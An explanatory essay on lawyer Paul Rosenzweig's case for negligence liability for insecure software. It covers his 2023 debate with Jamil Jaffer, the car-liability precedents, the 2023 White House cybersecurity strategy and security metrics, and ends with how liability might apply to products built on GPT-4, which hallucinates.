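# Paul Rosenzweig on AI liability, cybersecurity and national security law

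## Rosenzweig's career and the law on faulty software

Paul Rosenzweig is an American lawyer who writes on cybersecurity, surveillance and national security law. His main proposal on technology is that companies that write or install software carelessly should pay for the damage when an intruder gets in. They almost never do now, because software comes with a contract in which the customer gives up nearly every claim against the maker, American courts generally enforce that contract, and a separate rule bars most suits over purely financial losses. Lawyers had argued about this for decades when the Biden administration said in March 2023 that it would work with Congress to change it. Rosenzweig has applied the same reasoning, much more briefly, to products built on AI models.

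### Science, government and consulting

The R Street Institute's *Paul Rosenzweig* lists two science degrees before his law degree from the University of Chicago: a bachelor's in chemistry from Haverford College and a master's in chemical oceanography from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. He then clerked for a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. He has been a federal prosecutor and, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Former Federal Prosecutor Paul Rosenzweig Discusses Mueller's Testimony*, senior counsel to Kenneth Starr, who led the Whitewater investigation of President Bill Clinton.

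From 2005 to 2009 he worked at the Department of Homeland Security. George Washington University's *Paul Rosenzweig* describes him as the department's first deputy assistant secretary for policy. He teaches law at that university, and he founded and runs Red Branch Consulting, a small homeland security and cybersecurity firm. From 2009 to 2017 he was also a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A biography from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, says that he is a contributing editor of Lawfare, a website on national security law, and that he co-edited the third edition of a *Cybersecurity Handbook*.

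Rosenzweig joined the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as a senior fellow on November 20, 2017. He announced the move that day in *A Brief Personal Note* (2017), which quoted R Street's view that "externalities are real concerns that governments must sometimes address" and called the institute a good fit. An externality here is a harm that someone's choice imposes on other people, and Rosenzweig's case for software liability depends on this idea. R Street now lists him as a former fellow.

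Four years before that job, Rosenzweig (2013) pointed to two federal appeals court decisions in *The Growth of Cybersecurity Common Law Liability* that exposed service providers to third-party claims over careless security. He thought the decisions were "of modest immediate importance" but possibly "harbingers of the future." Neither case concerned software design, and he described extending liability to it as a further step.

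### Negligence, product liability and regulation

A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue without having a contract with the wrongdoer. In a claim for negligence, the most familiar tort, the victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a sensible person would have done in the same position, and thereby caused a loss for which a court can award money. In a June 2017 speech on car security, later published by the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy he advised, Rosenzweig described one of his consulting clients, whose system was effectively impossible to patch. He considered such a design "almost per se negligent," or careless on its face.

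Under the strict product liability that American courts developed for physical goods, a maker is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, no matter how careful the maker was.

Under regulation, an agency writes rules in advance, checks whether companies follow them, and can penalize a company before anyone has sued. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, brings proceedings against companies over unfair and deceptive practices, including some that involve poor data security.

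The phrase "software liability" can cover much of this, and DFRLab, in *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), calls it "a deceptively simple-sounding concept." Rosenzweig uses it to mean lawsuits brought after the harm and decided by whether the defendant took reasonable care.

### Why a customer with a loss rarely recovers it

Suppose a small wholesaler installs an ordering program. An intruder gets in through a flaw the maker knew about, and the wholesaler loses a week of sales. The wholesaler's lawyer would look first at the contract.

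A firm that buys software accepts the seller's terms by clicking a button before the program will run or, with boxed software, by opening the plastic shrink-wrap. Those terms include a disclaimer of responsibility for faults in the product. Rosenzweig debated the law professor Jamil Jaffer on this in June 2023. In the transcript, the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* (2023), he said that customers buy software "basically as is" and that there was "in practice no liability at all." Jaffer answered that the Federal Trade Commission had imposed some liability. Both can be right, since Rosenzweig was talking about what a customer can win in court.

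The lawyer might next ask a judge to set the disclaimer aside. Courts treat an ordinary sale as including an unwritten promise that the goods are fit for their normal use, called the "implied warranty of merchantability." The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted at least in part, governs such promises and lets sellers disclaim them. According to The New Republic's *We Need Strict Laws If We Want More Secure Software*, commentators in the 1980s expected the code to protect software buyers from unfair terms. Instead, since about the mid-1990s, courts have upheld the disclaimers in software licenses, accepting the code's assumption that buyer and seller have roughly equal bargaining power.

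Even without a disclaimer, judges have doubted that a buyer can expect secure software. When several banks sued a payment company over a huge data breach, a federal court in Texas held in 2011 that relying on a guarantee of absolute data security "would be unreasonable as a matter of law." Free services raise another difficulty, because a contract requires each side to give something of value. After hackers posted 6.5 million scrambled passwords from the networking site LinkedIn, a federal court in California dismissed the users' suit, partly because paying members had the same privacy policy as non-paying members and so had not shown that they paid anything for security.

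The wholesaler's remaining option is a tort suit, in which it has to show that the maker caused its loss, and courts have tended to blame the hacker alone. The economic loss rule is another obstacle. It generally limits tort suits to bodily injury and damage to other property, and a week of lost sales is neither. The US Supreme Court justified the rule in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986) on the ground that businesses can bargain over financial risk, and a buyer who accepts more of it can pay a lower price. A Texas court applied the rule to software in 2000, when the oil and gas company Hou-Tex sued a software firm that had allegedly failed to disclose or fix a bug. The rule defeated the negligence claim, so the court did not have to decide whether the firm owed its customer a duty of care.

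When asked in the debate why injured parties had not used the courts, Rosenzweig replied that the obstacle was "almost exclusively contractual in nature." That is too simple, because the economic loss rule would still be an obstacle for the wholesaler even if every disclaimer were void. It would also be an obstacle for people who never agreed to any terms, such as a customer of the wholesaler whose shop stood empty that week.

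This barrier does not block every suit. In a bank case that Rosenzweig recounted in the debate, someone with the correct login ordered a transfer to Romania, an alarm went off, and the bank sent the money anyway. The trial court ruled for the bank, but the appeals court reversed. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that no statute gives software makers general immunity. Section 230, the law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, does not cover software as such. The essay also cites litigation against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed and that plaintiffs linked to car crashes. The economic loss rule was no defense because those crashes caused physical injuries.

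### How car makers lost their disclaimers

Rosenzweig expects the law on faulty software to develop as the law on faulty cars did. The old rule was *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware," so a buyer hurt by a flaw in a car bore the loss. Car makers could also argue that they sold to dealers, not drivers, so an injured driver had no contract with the maker (no "privity of contract") on which to sue.

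Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, rejected that defense in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* in 1916. Buick had fitted a faulty wheel from another supplier. Cardozo held that a company selling a finished car had to test its parts, and that the duty to inspect grew with the danger. Dempsey (2023), in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*, reads the case as placing responsibility on the company best able to know about the parts. Drivers could now sue a manufacturer for negligence. According to Rosenzweig, the industry responded by putting disclaimers in its contracts.

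Those disclaimers came before the Supreme Court of New Jersey in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (1960). Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth in May 1955 as a present for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, with 468 miles on the car, she was driving at about 20 miles an hour when she heard a crack, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a brick wall. The crash damaged the front end too badly for anyone to find the defect, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claims for lack of proof. The implied warranty claim remained, but the back of the order form disclaimed that warranty. In 65 lines of fine print, Chrysler promised only to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles, whichever came first, if the owner paid to ship them to the factory.

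The court refused to enforce the clause. Every large American manufacturer used the same wording, which their trade association had drafted. The three biggest built 93.5 percent of the country's passenger cars in 1958, so a buyer had nobody to bargain with. Lawyers call such a document a contract of adhesion, which the stronger party writes and the weaker one can only accept or refuse. According to *Sales*, a law review note Odgers wrote at the time, the disclaimer was "invalid as against public policy," and the warranty protected the buyer's family and anyone else driving with permission.

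The Supreme Court of California went further and made manufacturers liable without relying on contract law. William Greenman was turning a piece of wood into a chalice on a Shopsmith, a combination power tool, when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had complained too late under the state's sales law. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), the court held that the deadline did not matter, because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when a defect in its product injures a person who uses it without inspecting it first. Justice Roger Traynor cited *Henningsen* as one of the decisions that had stopped manufacturers from defining their own responsibility. A year later, the court applied the rule to cars in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), after the brakes of a nearly new Ford had apparently applied themselves on a freeway. The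 dealer relied on a disclaimer with the same 90-day and 4,000-mile limits as Chrysler's, but Traynor called it "immaterial."

The 2023 transcript wrongly attributes the ruling on adhesion contracts for cars to "California v. Greenwood," a 1988 US Supreme Court decision that lets police search garbage left out for collection without a warrant. Rosenzweig seems to have been speaking without notes, but the transcript carries a warning about transcription errors, so the mistake may not be his. His description matches *Henningsen*, though the similar name suggests *Greenman*, a tort case about a power tool. A moment later he predicted that "New Jersey or California," the two states whose courts changed the rules for cars, would eventually change them for software.

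His history is accurate once the citation is corrected, but it fits software less neatly than he suggests. In the 2017 speech he compared the state of software law to that of car law in the mid-1960s. New Jersey and California had already thrown out the disclaimers by then, so the years between 1916 and 1960 are a closer match. The history also ends in strict liability, whereas he argues for negligence, not strict liability, for software. The people in these cases had broken bones and head wounds, and *Greenman* refers to "injury to a human being," whereas victims of most security breaches lose money or data. The New Republic's *Bad Code* acknowledges real parallels with the car safety crisis of the 1960s but sees "danger in over-relying on the analogies."

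One later pair of car cases does apply well to software. In *Evans v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a station wagon that lacked side-impact protection, reasoning that no manufacturer has to build an accident-proof car. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court said this was the wrong question, because nobody was demanding a crash-proof car and General Motors could have designed one that made crashes less harmful. Judges who dismiss software claims because perfect security is impossible are still reasoning as the *Evans* court did.

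### What the White House proposed in March 2023

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) takes the *Larsen* side of that argument. It calls for liability for companies that fail to take "reasonable precautions," but concedes that even the best security programs cannot prevent every flaw. The proposal, headed "Shift liability for insecure software products and services," is little more than a page long. It blames vendors for shipping products with known vulnerabilities or insecure default settings, and for using their market position to "fully disclaim liability by contract."

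The strategy created no liability by itself. The administration promised to work with Congress and the private sector on legislation, and Rosenzweig agreed in the debate that a president could not do this by executive action. The legislation was to have these parts:

- **Limits on disclaimers.** Manufacturers and software publishers "with market power" could no longer disclaim liability completely. The wording leaves room for partial disclaimers, and perhaps for full ones by small companies.
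- **A standard of care.** Companies would answer for falling short of the care they owe to consumers, businesses and providers of critical infrastructure, with higher standards in "specific high-risk scenarios."

Alongside the legislation, the administration said it would develop a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from liability if it has built and maintained its software securely. The safe harbor would draw on existing best practice, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and would change as tools improved.

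The White House also said that responsibility should not fall on end users, who often suffer the consequences, or on open-source developers whose freely shared components end up in someone else's commercial product. The company that sells the finished product would be responsible for it, much as Buick was for the wheel.

Such a law would weaken the disclaimer in the wholesaler's case and settle that the software maker owed the wholesaler some care. The proposal does not cover the economic loss rule or specify who could sue and for what kinds of loss, so Congress would have had to decide whether the wholesaler could recover for its lost week of sales.

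## The case for making software companies liable

The White House proposal put responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Rosenzweig had argued for that rule on economic grounds almost ten years earlier. He defended it in the June 2023 debate against Jaffer, who runs George Mason University's National Security Institute and has invested in cybersecurity companies.

### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

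Rosenzweig starts from the claim that poor security is a negative externality. A company buys the security that benefits it and ignores the damage a break-in would do to others. In the transcript from The Federalist Society, his example is Colonial Pipeline, whose fuel deliveries to the East Coast stopped after a hack in 2021. He said Colonial had plainly spent too little on updating its systems, because it would never have to pay for the four days when drivers had no gasoline.

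In *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, Rosenzweig (2013) explained the theory with the example of a railroad whose engines throw sparks onto hayfields. Devices to stop the sparks cost $100,000, and a farmer makes $5,000 a year from hay beside the track. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if the two could bargain at no cost, it would not matter which of them the law held responsible. The trains would keep running either way, because a liable railroad would pay the farmer $5,000 rather than buy the devices, and a farmer who had to bear the loss would stop growing hay there.

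Real bargaining costs time and money, though, and a long line of farmers would struggle to negotiate together. Coase's answer, as Rosenzweig presents it, is to estimate who could avoid the harm most cheaply and make that party pay. This is the least-cost avoider. On these figures it is the railroad once the sparks threaten more than 20 farms. (Rosenzweig wrote 100, which fits a $1,000 loss he had used earlier in the piece.)

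Software customers are in the farmers' position. They know less about the code than its makers do, have no real chance to negotiate, and cannot easily organize. In 2013 Rosenzweig concluded that the least-cost avoiders were probably software writers and internet service providers. He added that making the service providers liable would be unjust unless the law also clearly authorized them to monitor traffic and block malicious software.

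By 2023 Rosenzweig's emphasis had shifted. He argued that the least-cost avoider was "clearly" not the consumer, but was sometimes the coder and often the company that installed the software. Jaffer replied that this was no longer about software and would open banks, hotels and every other industry to lawsuits. Jaffer was right about the scope, since the White House proposal was aimed at software sellers, while Rosenzweig's reasoning covers any company whose weak security harms outsiders. Those outsiders would also need a way around the economic loss rule.

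### Who acts, with and without liability

Rosenzweig did not work through an example for software, so this one uses invented numbers. A vendor has 1,000 customers, and a flaw in its program gives each of them a 1 percent chance every year of a break-in that costs $100,000. The average loss is $1,000 a year per customer, or $1 million in total. The vendor can remove the flaw for $200,000, or each customer can protect itself for $2,000.

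| | Cost of prevention | Average yearly loss without liability | Average yearly loss with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $200,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Each customer | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

Without liability, neither the customers nor the vendor acts, because a customer would spend $2,000 to save $1,000 and the vendor would spend $200,000 to save nothing. If the vendor has to pay for the break-ins, it fixes the flaw, and the total cost in the first year falls from $1 million to $200,000. A negligence rule gives the same result if a court agrees that a reasonable vendor would have made the repair.

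The customers could also pay $200 each for the repair, which is Coase's bargain. The vendor could offer a safer version for $200 more. But customers will not pay extra if they cannot tell whether it is safer.

The answer depends on the numbers. If each customer could block the attack for $100 by installing an update, all 1,000 together would spend $100,000, half the price of the vendor's repair, and the customers would be the least-cost avoiders. If instead the chance of a break-in were 0.1 percent, the average loss for all the customers combined would be only $100,000 a year, and over a single year the repair would cost more than it saved.

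### Jaffer's objections

Jaffer denied that anyone had shown a market failure. He said that buyers ask for secure software, an industry exists to protect them, and large makers issue updates constantly. He argued that if security is still worse than the White House would like, that may be the result of a functioning market. Rosenzweig answered by reading out the dates of the most commonly exploited vulnerabilities on a list from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The dates ranged from 2017 to 2020. He said that makers had known about buffer overflows, a type of memory error, for 18 years and left them in place because fixing them was expensive and somebody else paid for the damage.

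Old flaws are evidence of bad security, but they do not prove that better security would be worth its price. But later in the debate, Jaffer accepted that "informational gaps" kept the market from working as well as it might. He wanted the government to close them by sharing classified intelligence about threats, and to try tax incentives before liability. The $200 bargain requires buyers to know which of two programs is safer. Intelligence about attackers would not help much with that, though it would help buyers decide how much protection to buy.

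Jaffer also explained the list differently. He said the makers had fixed those flaws, but the owners had not installed the fixes because they feared disrupting critical systems. If the law made the owners liable, they might take the systems offline. The New Republic's *Security Burden Shouldn't Rest Solely on Software User* reports a related view from the security expert Daniel Geer, who would leave the cost with users for now as the least bad choice.

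This is the case of the $100 update, and Rosenzweig's theory covers it because he would hold careless operators liable as well as careless makers. Missing updates also cannot explain why new programs contain long-known kinds of mistakes. Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, cites a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Of the weaknesses on the 2024 list, 21 were also on the 2023 list, and 15 were on every list from 2019 to 2023. Some of them have well-known fixes, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it.

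Jaffer argued that liability would deter start-ups and protect established companies, which can afford the lawsuits. He said that Europe had already shown this, and that American software led the world because the government had not interfered. Hyperdimensional supports his argument with a list of innovations that had protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and cell phone towers.

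Rosenzweig replied that almost every other American business has to take reasonable care and still innovates. The common law had required it through the steam and industrial revolutions, he said, and the prospect of lawsuits had not stopped Tesla from working on self-driving cars. Jaffer thought that cars had barely changed between the early 1900s and the electric car, and so were a poor example of innovation under liability.

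Neither man had evidence of cause and effect. Jaffer gave no figures for Europe, and Rosenzweig's examples of successful industries don't show which products were never made because of liability. Rosenzweig was more careful in 2013. He cited an estimate that cybercrime and espionage cost the American economy $100 billion a year, and suspected that better code would cost less than that. But he accepted that slower innovation might be a significant cost and wrote that "we don't know the answer."

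Dempsey thinks liability would encourage kinds of innovation that the market neglects. Google wrote 1.5 million lines of its Android 13 system in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and found no memory errors in that code. This supports a duty to use safer languages for new products, but not a duty to replace old code, which researchers at Google and Apple consider impractical on a large scale.

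Jaffer's last objection was to who would decide the cases. He doubted that an elderly federal judge could work out what secure software requires, and called juries the "worst case scenario." Part of Rosenzweig's reply is missing from the transcript, but his general position is that a duty of reasonable care changes along with good practice, while an agency has to rewrite its rules. Jaffer eventually agreed that liability adapts better than regulation, though he did not think it adapts well. If there had to be liability, he wanted it only for willful misconduct, which would exempt a vendor that never looked for the flaw in its program.

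Brandon Pugh of R Street, Rosenzweig's former institute, also had doubts. In SC Media's *Software liability*, he worried that people would exploit a badly designed system for money and sue good and bad companies alike. In *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Musser (2025) observes that reformers have focused on defining careless conduct, and asks what should happen once a court has found a company liable. That question doesn't arise in the example above, which assumes that the vendor pays exactly what its customers lose. A vendor that expected juries to award far more might spend too much on prevention or leave the market.

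### Small firms and open-source code

Rosenzweig would hold a start-up to a lower standard than Microsoft, because reasonable care would depend on what a company is capable of. Small businesses can similarly have simpler data security programs than Marriott. He admitted that regulation has an advantage here, because an agency can exempt every company below a certain size or revenue. Under a negligence rule, a small company may not know what the law required of it until a court decides.

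Open-source code is a harder case, because volunteers often write it and thousands of products may contain it. Like the White House, Rosenzweig would put the duty on the company that builds the code into a product. The company should keep a list of the components it uses and make some effort to check that they are not full of known flaws or written by hostile infiltrators.

Jaffer asked how a company with three or four programmers was supposed to discover that Russian agents had taken over a code library. Rosenzweig called this "a bit of a red herring" and changed the subject to AI. He could have answered that no sensible person would expect four programmers to uncover a foreign intelligence operation, so failing to do so would not be negligent. The company might still have to pay lawyers to prove that, which was Jaffer's original concern about start-ups.

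### A safe harbor that falls behind

A safe harbor like the one in the White House proposal would reduce that uncertainty, and both men supported the idea. Jaffer wanted the protection to be "bulletproof." As a congressional lawyer, he had worked on a bill to protect companies that share information about cyber threats, and he thought the narrower protection in the final 2015 law had made companies less likely to take part.

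Rosenzweig called a safe harbor critical to any liability system and "the hardest thing to implement." The obvious standards for one are NIST's, but the government takes about three years to update them. He estimated that a company following NIST's cybersecurity framework is 18 to 36 months behind the best current thinking. He expected standards for writing software to age more slowly, over months rather than weeks.

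The safe harbor weakens his own argument for liability. He prefers lawsuits to regulation partly because what counts as reasonable care changes with circumstances, but a safe harbor makes the outcome depend on a government document, as regulation does. If the vendor in the example had followed a two-year-old standard that didn't cover the flaw in its software, it would be immune and have no reason to spend the $200,000.

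A standard can also be wrong from the start. Scott (2025) recalls in *Counting the Costs* that NIST used to recommend complicated passwords and frequent changes. People responded by reusing old passwords and adding predictable endings such as "123!", which attackers learned to guess. A safe harbor based on that advice would have rewarded companies for following a practice that made accounts easier to break into.

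*Standards for Software Liability* offers a partial solution by basing liability on the product's features and the safe harbor on how the company developed it. Dempsey's 2025 article gives examples of features that could count against a vendor, such as default passwords and SQL injection vulnerabilities. Such a list would go out of date slowly, because the same weaknesses recur every year. The delay that worries Rosenzweig matters much more for new methods of attack.

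### Measuring security

The vendor's duty in the example depended on a 1 percent chance of a break-in, but nobody has a reliable figure for most real products. Rosenzweig, who had been working on this problem since 2019, wrote in *Conceptualizing the Mandate for the Bureau of Cyber Statistics* (2021) that private-sector tools such as a liability regime "will depend heavily on good metrics."

Rosenzweig (2019), in *Progress in Cybersecurity*, wanted measures of cybersecurity that were objective, numerical, comparable between systems, useful for deciding where to spend money, and as widely accepted as accounting rules. He praised a new framework from BSA, the software industry's trade association, because it included items an outsider could check, such as whether a product has a built-in password that nobody can change. He also thought BSA was brave to publish it, since somebody might try to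 enforce it in court. He disclosed that he had once given BSA executives a talk on liability reform, for which he received a trip to Napa but no fee.

That summer he and R Street asked people in the field whether security could be measured. *Preliminary Observations on the Utility of Measuring Cybersecurity* (Rosenzweig 2019) reports that big platforms and vendors thought their internal measures were good but would not publish them, partly because they feared the government would turn them into requirements. Many academics considered the project hopeless because attackers keep adapting. Companies that had to choose and install security products loved the idea but did not know what to count. Rosenzweig told the big companies that "trust us" was poor public policy. He told the academics that credit card thieves adapt too, and that good measures of card fraud exist. He did not have a measure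 yet, but suggested looking at intrusions, recovery after an intrusion, or spending per user.

Robert Taylor, a former acting general counsel of the Defense Department, replied three weeks later in *How to Measure Cybersecurity* (Taylor 2019). He objected that the number of past intrusions depends heavily on how often attackers tried. Two equally well-defended companies could get very different scores, and neither score would predict how the company would do against a stronger attacker. Taylor preferred to check whether a company had particular controls and procedures in place. An independent body could certify the result, and insurers could use the certificate to set premiums.

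Rosenzweig's later work with the security consultant Adam Isles answers much of this criticism. *Enterprise Cybersecurity Measurement* (Isles and Rosenzweig 2021) starts with the techniques that known groups of hackers use against a certain kind of business. The company tests its defenses against each technique, gives the more dangerous ones more weight, and combines the results into a score between 300 and 850, much like a credit score. The score measures the company's defenses, not its luck. Isles and Rosenzweig admit that the method suits large companies best and needs trusted outside assessors. It also has to take its dollar figures from the few public disclosures, such as the $1.8 billion that the credit bureau Equifax spent over its 2017 data breach.

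The proposed Bureau of Cyber Statistics was meant partly to produce better loss figures. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to rethink cybersecurity policy, recommended the bureau in 2020. Rosenzweig wanted it to combine existing data, start with the government's own networks, and find out which common security practices work. He favored compulsory reporting by companies but preferred a bureau without it to no bureau. He warned against ranking companies by name, which he called "scanning and scolding." In a two-page brief for the R Street Institute (2021), he and Sofia Lesmes urged Congress to pass a law creating the bureau. Representative Jim Langevin put the idea into a draft defense bill in 2022, according to the R Street Institute's *Taking the Measure of a National Cyber Metrics Program*.

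Three years later, Scott found that no single source tracked the harm from cyber incidents across the economy. Estimates for 2022 ranged from about $5 billion in reported losses worldwide, in an International Monetary Fund study, to $8.4 trillion, a figure quoted by a White House official. The sources also defined an incident differently. Public companies had filed nearly 200 incident reports with the federal securities regulator, but only seven included a cost. Scott wants companies to update their reports with estimates of the damage, and wants one existing office in the Department of Homeland Security to collect them.

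Jason Healey and Tarang Jain, writing in Lawfare, sort existing published figures into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences to see whether defenders are gaining on attackers. Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, quotes Healey's view that trends matter more than specific numbers. Trends may help a government judge its policies, but they are less useful to an insurer, which has to price each company's risk separately.

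### Why insurers need the numbers

Rosenzweig called insurance "the end result of a liability system." A vendor that could lose a lawsuit buys a policy, and if the insurer charges careful vendors less, the vendor saves money by being careful before anyone sues. This works only if insurers can tell careful vendors from careless ones, which Rosenzweig said they could not yet do. Everyone knows that asking for a second proof of identity is safer than relying on a password alone, but not how much safer it is or how much it is worth.

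New York's financial regulator told insurers in February 2021 to measure these risks rigorously and price policies by how well each customer's security program works. Insurers have their own claims records, but Scott points out that these cover only their customers and may leave out part of the cost.

Woods (2024) would give insurers a more active role, in which they compensate victims and then recover the money from the vendors of insecure software. Insurers could bring evidence that a single customer does not have, so liability might produce some of the information that Rosenzweig wants. Courts can also decide some cases without that information. They decided car cases for decades without knowing the exact chance that a wheel would break, and a jury does not need a statistic to see that shipping a product with the password "123456" is careless. The missing numbers would be a problem in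 close cases, such as the vendor's $200,000 repair.

### His forecast so far

At the end of the debate, Rosenzweig said that the Congress then in session would not pass a liability law, and he doubted that a later one would soon. He expected courts to adopt liability and guessed that some states would impose it within five to seven years (between June 2028 and June 2030). Jaffer thought Rosenzweig was probably right.

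As forecast, that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing such a law. A month later, Dempsey wrote that one would normally assume Biden's proposal was dead. The Record's *The struggle for software liability* says the government had carried out virtually all of the Solarium Commission's proposals, with software liability the "one glaring exception". Dempsey suggests starting with federal purchasing instead. Vendors would have to certify that their products lack certain well-known flaws, and would be liable to the government if the certification was false.

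Rosenzweig's prediction about the states runs to 2030, and so far they are moving in different directions. Louisiana's *HB190* (2026) would create a standard of care for "certain activities related to software and computer programs." The state House passed it 98 to 0 in March 2026, and a Senate committee considered it on May 5. The official summary does not mention security, so the bill may have little to do with hacking. Florida lawmakers have been considering protection from lawsuits for companies that invest in cybersecurity, according to Buese in *Florida's Renewed Push for Cyber Litigation Reform*. That would create a safe harbor without any new liability.

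His prediction about courts is the riskiest. The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law* argued in 2013 that software liability was unlikely to develop without legislation or regulation, because judges' reasons for upholding software contracts would also defeat tort and consumer protection claims. Hyperdimensional expects AI to end the industry's long freedom from such suits.

The European Union has gone further. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability rather than the negligence rule that Rosenzweig wants. Companies cannot disclaim this liability by contract, but free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but it would not compensate a wholesaler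 for lost sales.

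## Liability and regulation for AI

Rosenzweig brought AI into the June 2023 debate himself, to get away from Jaffer's question about Russian agents in open-source code. He gave the example of another small company building a product on GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released three months earlier. The short, unscripted exchange raised the problem of what reasonable care requires when everybody knows that a component makes mistakes and the company using it cannot repair it. His case for software liability had avoided this problem.

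### The exchange over GPT-4

In a Federalist Society transcript, Rosenzweig called GPT-4 a "known hallucinator," meaning that it sometimes presents false statements as fact. He said four people who built a product on it without accounting for that were "not being responsible." He was criticizing the deployer, the company that puts a model into a product, and did not say whether the developer, OpenAI, should pay for anything.

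Jaffer replied that hundreds of thousands of people were building on GPT-4, and that everyone knew it hallucinated. He said that if the law made them liable, they would all call their lawyers and the new products would never appear. Rosenzweig said the easy answer was for the company to tell customers that its product included GPT-4 and that GPT-4 sometimes hallucinated. Jaffer accepted this at once, since he had no objection to a rule that let companies escape liability by disclosing what they had done. Rosenzweig confirmed that disclosure would "probably be the right answer" in this context.

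Jaffer then pointed out that this conceded little, since such a notice was "just a standard shrink wrap disclaimer" and would end up in the fine print with all the others. Rosenzweig thought it would have to be more prominent, but did not say how prominent.

Rosenzweig was not satisfied and asked Jaffer whether a reasonable company would use ChatGPT without accounting for its hallucinations. Jaffer said yes, because the products people were building on it were going to "revolutionize the way the world works." Rosenzweig replied that most of the reasonable AI innovators he knew would never use ChatGPT. If those innovators set the standard of care, no notice would meet it, however prominent.

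Rosenzweig did not choose between telling customers about the model and keeping it out of the product. The moderator, Robert Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, suggested that the choice depends on what is reasonable given the product's purpose and what is at stake.

### When a warning should be enough

Rosenzweig objects to disclaimers in software contracts but would accept a warning for AI. These positions can be consistent, because a warning gives customers information to act on, while a disclaimer leaves them with the loss and does nothing to prevent it. But if the law treats a warning as a complete defense, it has the same effect as a disclaimer.

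Rosenzweig's own idea of the least-cost avoider gives a better test of a warning than its prominence does. A warning should be enough when it reaches the person who would be hurt and that person can avoid the harm with less effort or expense than the company can. For example, a restaurant owner who asks a chatbot to suggest names for new dishes can reject a bad one at a glance.

Now suppose the four programmers sell restaurants a program that summarizes public information about small food suppliers. (The numbers are invented.) It writes 100,000 summaries a year, and in one of every 500 the model makes up a case of food poisoning. The supplier loses a $2,000 order, and the restaurant loses $500 because it has to buy from a more expensive supplier.

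| Who could check the summaries | Cost of checking, per year | Own losses without checking, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The program's maker | $50,000 | $0 |
| The restaurants | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| The suppliers | Cannot check | $400,000 |

The maker puts a large notice on every summary. The restaurants read it but still do not check the summaries, because checking would cost them three times what the errors do. The suppliers never see the notice or the summary. If the notice protects the maker from lawsuits, the errors will keep costing $500,000 a year, even though $50,000 would have prevented them.

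Rosenzweig's case for software liability was about people like these suppliers, or the drivers who could not buy gasoline after the Colonial Pipeline hack. Disclosure to customers does not help them. He may have been about to make this point when he began a sentence with "And then if I use" and broke off, saying he did not want to chase it too far.

Even people who see a warning may ignore it. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file. Yet *ChatGPT Is Not a Lawyer* (Cheng and Marquetti, 2026) cites a database of more than 900 cases worldwide that contained AI-generated errors. The database does not show how many lawyers heeded the notice, so the warning may still have done some good. But lawyers can look up a court decision in minutes and are better placed than most users to catch a false statement. The clients in those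 cases also relied on their lawyers to check, because they could not do it themselves.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American product law by the American Law Institute, a warning does not replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. This helps explain why Rosenzweig might treat the two kinds of flaw differently. Programmers had known for years how to prevent a buffer overflow, whereas nobody building on GPT-4 in 2023 could stop the model from hallucinating. A small company using the model could check the output, limit what its product did, or warn people.

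He knew this might change. In an episode of Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast* from around the time of the debate, he pointed to potentially promising research by OpenAI on reducing hallucination.

Companies can also measure the problem better than they could in 2023. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, measures how often a model answers wrongly and how often it declines to answer.

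A model that seldom guesses can still give more false answers than one that guesses often, if it can answer fewer questions correctly. If every guess is wrong, a model that can answer 90 questions out of 100 and guesses on half of the rest gives five false answers, while one that can answer only 40 and guesses on a tenth of the rest gives six. Still, a company that builds on AI can now compare models before it picks one. If it chose a model that often guesses for a task where guesses hurt people, a notice that AI sometimes hallucinates would be a weak defense.

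### Why he prefers lawsuits to an agency

When Strayer asked about security rules for critical infrastructure, Rosenzweig said this was where he started "moving over towards Jamil's side." He thought federal regulation was slow, and that the government often knew less than the companies it regulated. He also thought big companies could sway agencies in their favor more easily than they could sway courts. (The transcript has "regulatory caveator," apparently a mishearing of "regulatory capture.") Another of his concerns was that regulatory penalties were often punitive and sometimes criminal. He called liability his "middle way" between regulation and a market he did not trust to produce good security.

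These are reasons to distrust agencies, but lawsuits have some of the same faults. A court acts only after somebody has been hurt, and then takes years. Judges know less about AI than a specialist agency would, although plaintiffs can force a company to hand over internal documents and juries can award punitive damages. The point about regulatory capture is stronger, because a company that wants to weaken a negligence rule has to win in many courts rather than lobby one office. But Jaffer's complaint that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot absorb lawsuits also applies to AI, and Rosenzweig had conceded that an agency could exempt small firms more easily.

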